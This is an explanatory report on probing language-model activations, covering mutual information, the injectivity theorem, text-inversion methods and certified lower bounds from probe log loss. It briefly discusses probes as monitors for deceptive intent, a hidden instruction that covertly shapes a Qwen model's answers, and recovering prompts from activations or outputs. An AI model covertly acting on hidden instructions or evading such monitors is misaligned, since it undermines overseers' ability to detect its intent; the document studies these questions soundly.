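# Measuring how much a model internally represents a concept, and the limits of information estimates

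## Concepts, activations and bits: what is being measured

A large language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and computes the next word from the last of them. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. People who study or oversee AI models often want to know how much the activations reveal about a property of the text or situation, such as whether a statement is false or a request is harmful. Any such property that someone can label counts as a concept. To measure how much a model represents a concept, researchers usually leave the model unchanged and train a probe, a separate and much smaller predictor that guesses the label from the activations.

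Probing began as a way to find out what a given layer contains. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have since used probes for safety, to monitor a running model for high-stakes conversations or deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than a classifier that works on the text. Someone measuring a concept may therefore want to know whether the information is present, how easily it can be extracted, or whether the model acts on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a successful probe shows that the information is present but does not show that the model uses it.

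For years the usual measure was accuracy, the share of correct guesses on texts outside the probe's training set, and most probing studies still report only that, according to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026). A typical result, recounted in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), is a probe on layer 12 of Meta's Llama-3-8B that tells true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Such a figure is hard to interpret without a point of comparison, as Belinkov (2021) illustrates in *Probing Classifiers* by asking whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a small neural network to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. It reached 97.3% accuracy, but the same kind of network reached 92.8% on tags assigned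 to words at random. Accuracy also barely separates a trained model from one with random weights, as Voita and Titov (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. These problems pushed researchers towards information theory, which has units and a natural maximum.

### From a text to a point in space

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers, and each layer holds 2,560 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) ran 85 prompts through the model and kept the numbers at the last token of each prompt, from the input embedding and all 34 layers, which gives 35 × 2,560 = 89,600 numbers per prompt. A probe is usually trained on one layer at a time, so each prompt is a point in 2,560-dimensional space.

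Information theory applies to random variables, and the randomness here comes from the choice of text. C is the label of a text drawn at random from a collection, and H is the vector of activations that the model computes for that text. In the usual set-up the model adds no randomness, since the same text always gives the same vector. Any figure in bits therefore describes a model together with a collection of texts and a set of labels, and it can change when the collection changes even if the model stays the same.

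### Uncertainty before and after looking

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that the goal of probing is to estimate a single quantity, the mutual information between the concept and the activations. Its starting point is entropy, the average uncertainty about the concept before anyone has observed anything:

Ent(C) = − Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

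Here p(c) is the probability that the concept takes the value c, and the sum is over all its values. (Textbooks write entropy as H(C), but this report uses "Ent" because H stands for the activations.) With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Natural logarithms give nats, the unit machine learning software commonly uses for losses. One bit is 0.693 nats. A yes/no concept that holds in half of the texts has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. If it holds in a tenth of them, the entropy is 0.469 bits, and if it holds in a hundredth, the entropy is only 0.081 bits, because the answer is almost always "no".

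Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once an observer has seen the activations:

Ent(C | H) = average over h of [ − Σ p(c | h) log₂ p(c | h) ]

In this formula p(c | h) is the true probability of the label c among texts that produce the activations h. Mutual information is the drop from the one to the other:

I(C; H) = Ent(C) − Ent(C | H)

The mutual information between a concept and a model's activations is the average number of bits by which seeing the activations reduces an observer's uncertainty about the concept. This assumes that the observer has unlimited computing power and knows exactly p(c | h), the probability of each concept value c given activations h.

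The remaining uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so I(C; H) can never exceed Ent(C). A balanced yes/no concept carries at most 1 bit, however large the model. A figure in bits is therefore hard to interpret without the concept's entropy. For example, 0.4 bits is 40% of the maximum for a balanced concept, but 85% for a concept that holds in a tenth of the texts. *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) gives the upper bound as the larger of the two variables' entropies. The smaller entropy is also an upper bound, and it is the one that limits I(C; H) when the concept is a yes/no label.

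In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a vector for one of nine concepts to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list. Nine equally likely concepts have an entropy of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, which is the most information the answers could give about the concept. The researchers used the model's own output stage to convert the activations of intermediate layers into answers, and compared these with the concept they had added. The best of 24 ways of prompting gave 1.66 bits, or 52% of the maximum. This figure is an average across concepts, and accuracy ranged from 99.9% for "programming" to zero for "cats" and "bread".

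### What a probe's score measures

Nobody knows p(c | h) for a real model. A probe supplies an approximation q(c | h), and log loss (also called cross-entropy) scores that approximation on n labelled texts outside the training set:

log loss = − (1/n) Σ log₂ q(cᵢ | hᵢ)

Log loss is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels, and it grows without limit as the probability of a correct label approaches zero. Voita and Titov interpret it as the number of bits per label that a sender needs to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations and the probe.

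How much of that loss comes from the probe's own errors? The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the cost of using q when the truth is p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) log₂ [ p(c) / q(c) ]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Pimentel and colleagues write out how the pieces fit together:

expected log loss = Ent(C | H) + average over h of KL( p(· | h) ‖ q(· | h) )

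Since the last term is never negative, a probe's expected log loss is never less than the remaining uncertainty, so the probe's result is a lower bound on the mutual information. Mutual information can also be defined as the KL divergence of the joint distribution of C and H from the distribution they would have if they were independent. Several general-purpose estimators are based on this definition.

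One theorem constrains every method. The data processing inequality holds that, for any function g,

I(C; g(H)) ≤ I(C; H)

so no computation on the activations can add information about the concept. Rounding them or keeping only ten coordinates may lose information but cannot create any. The same goes for passing them through the model's next layer, with one proviso: the inequality then covers the activations at all token positions taken together. The vector at a single position can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention, the mechanism that links positions, copies material into it from elsewhere in the text. And since the model computes its activations from the text, they cannot contain more about the concept than the text does.

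### An example with a known answer

For real activations the true mutual information is out of reach, so it helps to have a case where the answer is exact. Suppose that the concept holds in half of the texts. One coordinate of the activations equals +m plus noise when the concept holds, and −m plus noise when it does not, and the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The values form two bell-shaped clusters with centres 2m apart. Given a value h, the probability that the concept holds is

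p(yes | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2mh))

The best guess is "yes" when h is positive and "no" when it is negative. That guess is right with probability Φ(m), the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below m.

When m = 1, the best accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1%. If h = 0.5, the probability of "yes" is 73% and 0.84 bits of uncertainty remain. If h = 2, the probability is 98% and 0.13 bits remain. The average remaining uncertainty over all values of h is 0.514 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.514 = 0.486 bits (0.337 nats).

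| m | Best accuracy | Remaining uncertainty | True mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.514 bits | 0.486 bits |
| 3 | 99.87% | 0.006 bits | 0.994 bits |

Communications engineers have known this set-up for decades as a binary signal in Gaussian noise. Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, give the integral in nats, and *Ergodic Mutual Information for Generalized Fadings* (2019) gives it in bits:

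I(C; H) = 1 − average over u of log₂( 1 + e^(−2m² − 2mu) ), with u a standard Gaussian variable

The latter paper also quotes an approximation, 1 − e^(−0.6507 m²), which gives 0.478 for m = 1, close enough to the exact 0.486 for a quick check. *Reading Qubits with Sequential Weak Measurements* (2025), a physics paper, notes that the exact formula holds in any number of dimensions if the noise is equally strong in every direction. In that case, m is half the distance between the two centres divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Two clusters in 2,560 dimensions with centres two standard deviations apart therefore also carry 0.486 bits.

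Accuracy can miss information in the activations, and it ignores a probe's confidence. In the example, keeping only the sign of h leaves the best accuracy at 84.1% but lowers the information from 0.486 to 0.369 bits. A probe that guesses by the sign and always reports 84.1% confidence has a log loss of 0.631 bits. This is 0.117 bits above the minimum, and the difference is the average KL divergence. A probe that makes the same guesses with 99% confidence has the same accuracy but a log loss of 1.07 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by always reporting 50%. The best possible accuracy also doesn't determine the mutual information. If activations determined the label completely in 68.3% of texts and revealed nothing about it in the rest, the best accuracy would again be 84.1%, but the mutual information would be 0.683 bits.

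### The choices behind a reading

In the two-cluster example, everything is given in advance, but with a real model someone has to choose the concept, where in the model to look, the texts, the reader and how much data to use. Each choice can change the result.

In these measurements, the concept is defined entirely by its labels. In the 2026 experiment, falsehood and impossibility lay along different directions in Gemma's activations, so a label that combines them measures a mixture. "Harmful" is even harder to label because reasonable labellers disagree about it, and their disagreement limits how well any probe can score.

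The measurement also depends on the layer and token position the activations come from. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes a common procedure that takes activations from every layer and uses either the vector at the last token or the average over all tokens. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses the last token because each position in these models can draw only on the text before it, so the last one has access to the whole text. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the information about the added concept peaked at layers 61 and 62 of 64 and then dropped, so measuring only the final layer would have given a lower figure.

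The text collection may be the easiest choice to get wrong. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that truth probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a decision threshold for detecting harmful requests, when set on one dataset, does not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful. A monitor with that error rate would be hard to use in practice, and its score on the original data might not have revealed the problem.

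The amount of information measured also depends on the reader, meaning the person or program that extracts the concept from the activations. Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited powers. A linear probe is far weaker because it can only take a weighted sum of the activations. Extractable information is the part of the information that a specified reader can extract with specified resources. There is some theoretical reason to expect weak readers to do well. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves that a language model's activations are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the underlying concepts, provided, among other conditions, that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about those concepts. The paper notes that real datasets may not meet such idealised conditions exactly.

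Finally, labelled texts cost money, and having few of them limits what researchers can conclude. With 85 prompts in 2,560 dimensions, a linear rule can almost always fit any yes/no labelling perfectly, even a random one, so only accuracy on held-out texts is informative. That accuracy is also noisy. An accuracy of 84% on 100 test texts has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. Barez and colleagues therefore ask researchers to repeat the measurement across random seeds and data splits and report how stable it is.

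## Why exact mutual information cannot rank layers or models

Researchers often want to rank layers or models by how much they represent a concept, perhaps to find the best layer to monitor or to show that training taught a model something. Exact mutual information can't provide this ranking because it is the same for nearly every layer of nearly every language model, trained or untrained. It equals the information that the text itself contains about the concept. Pimentel and colleagues made this argument in 2020, in the paper that proposed mutual information as the goal of probing. Their argument needed an assumption about the model, which other researchers proved in 2025 for the kind of model in general use today.

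### The equal-information theorem

Let S be a text drawn at random from a collection, and let f be the computation that turns a text into activations, so the activations of S are H = f(S). The argument has three steps.

1. The activations are a function of the text. By the data processing inequality, I(C; H) ≤ I(C; S).
2. Suppose that different texts always give different activations. Mathematicians call such a function injective. Someone with a complete table of texts and their activations could then look up any vector and find the text behind it, so the text is also a function of the activations: S = f⁻¹(H).
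3. The data processing inequality applies to this inverse function too, which gives I(C; S) ≤ I(C; H).

The two inequalities together leave only one possibility:

I(C; H) = I(C; S)

Pimentel and colleagues wrote this proof for BERT, a 2018 Google model, and for grammatical labels, but it doesn't depend on either. They concluded that searching for syntax in a model's activations makes no sense under this measure, because the answer is known in advance. Researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

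Suppose there are four equally likely texts, two of which have the concept. Layer A places them at the corners of a square, with the two "yes" texts at opposite corners. Layer B places both "yes" texts on the left and both "no" texts on the right. All four points are distinct in both layers, so the exact mutual information between layer and concept is 1 bit in both. A linear probe can extract almost the whole bit from layer B. On layer A, it can do no better than predict 50% for every text, which gives a log loss of 1 bit and therefore no information. Most people would say that layer B represents the concept better, but exact mutual information is the same for both layers.

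### Do different texts give different activations?

Pimentel and colleagues defended their assumption by arguing that two sentences should practically never map to the same vector, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many points in a space of real-valued vectors. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because networks contain steps that merge different inputs, such as normalization, which discards some of the differences between vectors.

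*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) gives the proof for decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT, Llama and Gemma, in which each position draws only on the text before it. The theorem covers only the activations at the last token. With probability one over the random initial weights, any two different prompts up to a fixed length give different last-token vectors, both before training and after any finite number of training steps.

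The argument starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and lets the weights θ vary. The quantity of interest is the squared distance between the two last-token vectors:

D(θ) = ‖h(s; θ) − h(s′; θ)‖²

A transformer combines additions, multiplications, exponentials, square roots and smooth activation functions, so D is real-analytic, meaning that around every point a power series gives its exact value. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For instance, the polynomial x² − 1 is zero at only two points, and a number picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either one.

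It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off everything except the embeddings of the last token and its position. Otherwise, the prompts differ at an earlier token, which one attention head can copy into the last position. So D is not zero everywhere, and the set of weights that make the two prompts collide has zero volume. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the set of weights that make any pair collide also has zero volume, and random initialization will not land in it.

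The probability that the weights land in that set and cause a collision stays at zero after each training step, whichever batches of data are used. This is because a step of gradient descent is a real-analytic map from old weights to new ones. It can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the result to each layer separately and to Adam-type optimizers. At any given layer, either some pair of prompts has the same representation under every setting of the weights, or almost no setting gives any two prompts the same representation. The input embedding is the first kind, because at the last position it holds only the last token and its place in the text, so prompts of equal length that end in the same token have the same embedding there. At a single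 position, exact mutual information can therefore distinguish the input embedding from the layers above it, but it has the same value for every layer from the first attention layer upwards.

### Collision tests and exceptions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six real models. They compared every pair among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, about 5 billion pairs in all, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle one and 0.620 at the last, all far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest neighbours and appended every word in the vocabulary to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, and again found no collisions.

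Someone can still force a collision by giving two words the same embedding vector, or by making two position embeddings equal and adjusting the other weights to match. The theorem doesn't cover activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because they are not real-analytic. It also doesn't cover quantization, which rounds numbers to a small set of values. Rounding the weights seems to do little harm in practice, since Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

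The most important exception is that computers store numbers with finite precision. Von Strauss points out that weights in a computer lie on a finite grid, where the argument about zero volume no longer strictly holds. The number of possible vectors is also finite. The last-token vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, and a token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits to specify. Beyond roughly 3,860 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. The model accepts prompts far longer than that. However, most of these token sequences are gibberish, and a collection of real texts contains only a tiny fraction of them.

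For real texts, rounding has to be coarse before it makes different vectors identical. Two vectors stay distinct if rounding moves each by less than half the distance between them. On texts from film reviews and the web, von Strauss found no collisions at the usual 16-bit precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Even these collisions would barely change the mutual information. In a collection of 100,000 equally likely prompts, these pairs involve at most 3,426 prompts, or 3.4% of the total, so the collisions could lower the mutual information with a yes/no concept by at most 0.034 bits.

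### Distinct but very close

Two texts can have different vectors that are nearly useless for telling them apart. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that, under certain assumptions about position encoding, repeating the last token of a sequence changes the last-token vector by an arbitrarily small amount as the sequence grows. In Google's Gemma 7B, the distance between the vectors for two strings of ones fell to about the limit of machine precision at around 50 digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. These results are consistent with the later injectivity proof, which guarantees only that the distance is not exactly zero.

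Activations for different ordinary words can also be close together. *TIDE* (2026) compared sentences that differed in a single word, such as "their" and "there", in a Llama-type model with a billion parameters. The activations for these pairs stayed close until the last few layers.

Whether two prompts' activations are too close to tell apart depends on how much activations vary for reasons unrelated to the text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran the same prompts through TinyLlama-1.1B in two common 16-bit number formats. The two sets of activations differed by 0.002 on average at the first layer and by 0.93 at the last. These differences are about as large as the distances between the closest prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, though the comparison is rough because the models are different. An observer who knew the number format could account for the rounding, but if the format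 varied without the observer's knowledge, rounding would act as noise and make the closest prompts hard to tell apart.

### What it costs to recover the text

Step 2 of the theorem assumes a table of all possible texts, which nobody could build. Nikolaou and colleagues found a practical substitute, an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the activations at every position of a layer. Since the first vector depends only on the first token, SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that vector, then keeps that token and does the same at each later position. The number of attempts is at most the text length times the vocabulary size. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

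Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method to future work. This matters because many probes use the last vector.

How well inversion works also depends on the search method. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used GPT-2's last-layer activations at all positions and searched in a continuous space before choosing each token. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the number of search steps and checking up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%. Most errors were common function words, which have many close neighbours among the embeddings. The better setting took about 31 seconds per token, compared with 0.65 for SIPIT on the same prompts. The activations contained the same information in every case, so the differences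 in recovery and time came from the search.

### What a difference between layers measures

If the exact figure is the same everywhere, why do probes score so differently from layer to layer? Expected log loss is the remaining uncertainty plus the probe's average KL divergence from the truth. For two layers with equal information, the remaining uncertainty cancels out:

log loss at A − log loss at B = average KL at A − average KL at B

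Suppose a probe trained on layer 5 has a log loss of 0.5 bits and one trained on layer 20 has a log loss of 0.2 bits. Apart from sampling error, the 0.3-bit gap arises entirely because the layer 5 probe falls further short of a perfect probe. More powerful probes with enough training data would shrink the gap, and perfect probes would close it.

Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations identify both the word and its context, so in theory they cannot contain less information than fastText's vectors. But in six of the eleven languages, the BERT probe did no better than the fastText probe. For Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, while the fastText probe left 0.23.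 Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set.

The same reasoning applies to a trained network and one with random weights. Both are injective, so both preserve all the information in the text. Even a network that assigned each text a random vector, with no computation on its content, could get the same score. The spacing between prompts does not necessarily distinguish a trained network from an untrained one either. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and found that the gaps between its closest prompts, relative to the size of the vectors, stayed within a narrow band around their starting values throughout training.

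Probe scores can still be useful for ranking layers by how easily a particular kind of probe, with a particular amount of data, can extract the concept. For someone building a monitor, this is often more relevant than exact mutual information.

### Knowledge stored in fixed weights

Another reason mutual information does not measure what a model has learned is that its definition assumes an observer who knows the exact probability of each label given each input. Consider a set of statements about which city is the capital of which country, half of them true. The text of each statement determines whether it is true, so the text carries the full 1 bit about the label. A person who knows no geography could not tell which statements are true, but the observer in the definition already knows every capital. The activations of a random network also carry 1 bit, because they identify the statement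 and the observer already knows whether it is true.

A trained model's knowledge of capitals sits in its weights, which are constants once training ends. A constant has zero entropy, so it shares no information with anything. To include the weights in the calculation, one would have to treat them as random too, for instance by considering all the models that training might have produced from different datasets. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) starts with such a definition but gives it up as a way to measure a particular model, because there is only one dataset and one trained model, and entropy cannot be estimated from a single sample.

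"How much do language models memorize?" uses a definition based on compression instead. If having the model makes it possible to write a text in fewer bits, the bits saved count as information the model holds about that text. In the paper's experiments, GPT-style models trained on random strings, whose information content is known exactly, could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure measures how much training data a model can memorize, not how much it represents a particular concept, but it shows that a different definition of information can assign a sensible number to fixed weights.

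*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, reached superhuman strength using only the rules and a training procedure, with no human games. Both are short, and computation cannot add information, so classical information theory implies that the large trained network contains hardly any. Finzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the theory is wrong to assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Anyone with limited computing power can learn a great deal from the trained network that they could not have worked out from the rules.

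### Where mutual information is still the right target

Mutual information can be useful for comparisons when some of the text's information is actually lost before it reaches the reader, because many texts give the same reading or noise makes the readings of different texts overlap.

**Single neurons and subspaces.** In exact arithmetic, even one neuron with a smooth activation function would usually take a different value for every text, so the theorem would apply to it too. But a neuron stored at 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values, and a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero for a large share of texts. Suppose a neuron is active in 60% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Whether it is active then carries 0.214 bits of information about whether a request is harmful. Researchers can compute this without training a probe, from the counts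 of harmful and harmless requests with the neuron active and inactive, and compare it fairly with the figure for another neuron. They can do the same for a few directions in activation space if everyone uses the same resolution.

**Pooled and quantized features.** Averaging a text's input word embeddings, without position information, discards word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average, so if the two are equally likely, the information about who bit whom falls from 1 bit to zero. In deeper layers, attention has already mixed word order into the vectors, so their exact average usually still identifies the text. Coarse rounding can also lose information, as keeping only the sign did in the two-cluster example.

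**Noisy channels.** If someone adds random noise to activations before storing or sending them, the text can no longer be recovered with certainty. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, recovered 94% of text passages exactly from clean GPT-2 activations, and none after adding noise scaled to how sensitive the model's predictions were to each coordinate. Assuming an unlimited reader makes sense for privacy, because a defender wants a guarantee against the strongest possible attacker. Bell's results show the risk of assuming a weaker one. One scheme looked thirteen times better than the alternatives, but an attacker that accounted for the shape of the noise succeeded every time.

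**Output text.** A language model assigns probabilities to possible responses, and the user normally sees one response sampled from them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity result to these probabilities, so in theory the complete set still identifies the prompt. Sampling a single response loses information. In the paper's experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a hidden instruction to love a certain animal made the model name that animal as its favourite 98% of the time, against 4% with no instruction. If the instruction is present half the time, checking whether one answer names the animal gives 0.81 bits of information about whether the instruction is there.

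More samples of a model's output reveal more about its prompt, even when the output is on an unrelated topic. Hu and colleagues' method reconstructed a prompt from 10,000 number sequences that the model had written under such an instruction, and the reconstructed prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. *PTP* (2026) also treats output as a random response to a prompt, and trains a second model to recover the prompt from the output.

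### Two ways out

None of these cases covers the comparison researchers most often want, between the full activations of two layers or two models. For that, they need a measure that accounts for how hard the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to define ease of extraction rigorously but did not attempt it themselves.

One approach measures the effort needed to extract a concept, using the total description length of its labels, including the bits needed to learn the rule that predicts them. This length is short for a concept that is easy to read, because the rule is simple and can be learned from few labelled examples. The other approach fixes in advance which predictors are allowed and measures how much they can learn from the activations. This measure is called V-information, and unlike mutual information, it can increase when someone decrypts a message.

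## Getting a lower bound in bits from an ordinary probe

Nobody can compute the exact mutual information between a concept and a real model's activations, but anyone who has trained a probe can show that it is at least a certain number of bits. The calculation needs only the concept's entropy and the probe's log loss on texts outside its training set:

certified information = Ent(C) − log loss

If a concept holds in half of the texts and a probe has a log loss of 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the concept.

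### Why the estimate cannot be too high on average

The bound follows from the earlier formula that splits a probe's expected log loss into the remaining uncertainty Ent(C | H) and the average KL divergence. For a single text, with p the true probability of the label and q the probe's prediction, the split is

−log₂ q(c | h) = −log₂ p(c | h) + log₂ [ p(c | h) / q(c | h) ]

Averaging this over texts and labels gives the formula, and subtracting both sides from Ent(C) then gives

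Ent(C) − expected log loss = I(C; H) − average KL

KL divergence is never negative, so the left side never exceeds the mutual information. The derivation holds for any probe, from a linear rule to a deep network. (Contrastive methods, which train a network to match activations with their labels, also give lower bounds, with limits of their own.)

The lower bound is guaranteed for the expected log loss. On a finite set of texts, the estimate can exceed the true value by chance, and it can be far too high if it is computed on the probe's own training texts.

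### The procedure

1. **Split the texts by source.** Texts that share an origin, such as the same article or conversation, belong in the same part. Otherwise the probe can recognise a source from training and recall its label. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. Each of their 500 facts came with one correct and one incorrect answer, and they kept both on the same side of the split.

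2. **Train the probe** on the largest part, and choose the layer and the type of probe on a validation part. Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer on the same facts they used for scoring. This does little harm when many layers score about equally well, as they did there, but it tends to make the result too high.

3. **Calibrate on a separate part.** A probe is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that 90% of the texts to which it gives a probability of 90% really have the concept. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, describe two common corrections. Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds of every prediction by one number, and isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing curve. With few labels the simpler correction is safer because it has less room to overfit.

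4. **Score the probe once on the final part.** If half of the texts have the concept by design, its entropy is exactly 1 bit. Otherwise the entropy has to come from the label proportions in the same collection.

5. **Put an interval on the result.** Each text contributes its own loss, so the standard error is the standard deviation of the losses divided by the square root of the number of texts. If texts come in groups, the groups are the independent units. Mishra and colleagues therefore resampled whole facts 1,000 times to get their intervals.

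Ignoring groups can understate standard errors by a factor of more than three, according to a finding by Miller cited in *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model evaluations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual normal-approximation intervals for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items.

Log loss makes small samples especially risky because a few confident errors can dominate the average. Suppose a probe gives the correct label a probability of one in a million in one text out of 500. The loss on each such text is 19.9 bits, and together these texts add 0.04 bits to the expected log loss, but a test set of 200 texts has a 67% chance of containing none of them. A simple precaution is to cap the probe's confidence before scoring, for instance at 99.9%, which limits the loss on any text to 10 bits.

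### Two probes with the same accuracy

Suppose a concept applies to half of the texts and two probes make identical guesses, which are right 90% of the time. One always reports 90% confidence and the other always reports 99.9%.

| Reported confidence | Cost of a right guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Log loss | Certified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.152 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
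| 99.9% | 0.001 bits | 9.97 bits | 0.998 bits | 0.002 bits |

The second probe gains very little on its right guesses and loses about 10 bits on each wrong one. On 1,000 independent test texts, the first probe's estimate has a 95% interval of about ±0.06 bits, and the second's is three times as wide.

Temperature scaling corrects the second probe's confidence. A confidence of 99.9% corresponds to log-odds of 6.91, and 90% to 2.20, so multiplying the second probe's log-odds by 0.318 turns it into the first probe and recovers the 0.531 bits. The activations already contained this information, and scaling doesn't change the probe's guesses.

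Choi and colleagues prove limits on such an estimate based on the probe's accuracy. For a balanced yes/no concept and 90% accuracy, the upper limit is 0.9 bits. The lower limit also depends on the smallest probability the probe gives to a correct label, so accuracy alone gives no lower limit unless the probe's confidence is capped.

Calibration cannot repair every loss, however. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split the gap between the estimate and the truth into two parts:

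average KL = miscalibration + I(C; H | score)

The score is the probe's output probability. The second term is the information lost when the probe reduces the activations to that probability. Recalibration changes only the score, so it can remove the first term but not the second.

In the two-cluster example, the probe that used only the sign of h and reported 99% confidence had a log loss of 1.07 bits. Of this, 0.514 bits is real uncertainty, 0.117 bits comes from keeping only the sign, and 0.435 bits comes from miscalibration. Perfect recalibration would raise the estimate from −0.07 to 0.369 bits. Reaching the true 0.486 bits would require a probe that uses more than the sign of h.

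Real probes can be badly calibrated too. In the medical study, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.341 across four models and four writing styles. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the probe's scores, lowered this to 0.135. Isotonic regression lowered it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the 100 calibration statements. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that an average gap of e adds at least 2e² nats to the log loss. That is at least 0.34 bits for a gap of 0.341 and 0.05 bits for a gap of 0.135. These figures are rough because small samples inflate measured gaps.

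This matters because the probes had little information to lose. On text in the style of their training data, a random correct statement scored higher than a random incorrect one 77.5% of the time (an AUROC of 0.775). Two Gaussian clusters with that much overlap carry a little under 0.2 bits about whether a statement is correct. Without calibration, the probes would probably have given no positive lower bound, even though they ranked statements far better than chance.

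*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives another example of similar ranking with different calibration. It compared a probe on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model with the probability in the model's answer. The two had almost the same AUROC, 0.756 and 0.758, but the average calibration gap was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the answer's probability.

*Concept Component Analysis* measured the remaining uncertainty about 27 concepts by the entropy of the probe's own predictions, without comparing them with the true labels. This makes overconfidence look like information. By that measure, the 99.9% probe leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty and seems to show 0.989 bits of information, but the lower bound computed with the true labels is only 0.002 bits. The paper found lower entropies in larger models from Pythia, a family of open language models. That trend may be real, but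 larger models also have longer activation vectors, which make it easier for a probe to fit its training set perfectly and become overconfident.

### Negative estimates

Mutual information is never negative, but the estimate is negative whenever a probe's log loss exceeds the concept's entropy. The probe's predictions are then worse than those made by ignoring the activations and always giving the concept's overall frequency as its probability. We learn nothing about the activations from a negative estimate, because we already knew that the mutual information was at least zero.

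Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) found an extreme case with multilingual BERT in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*. One of their probes modelled the activations for each grammatical category as Gaussian. They divided its estimates by the entropy of the property, so the maximum was 1, and averaged them over 29 combinations of language and property. The average was −0.15 with 10 of BERT's 768 coordinates and −3.97 with 100. With all 768 it was −1,067, while a linear probe reached 0.78. Extra coordinates cannot reduce the true information, so the fall came entirely from the probe.

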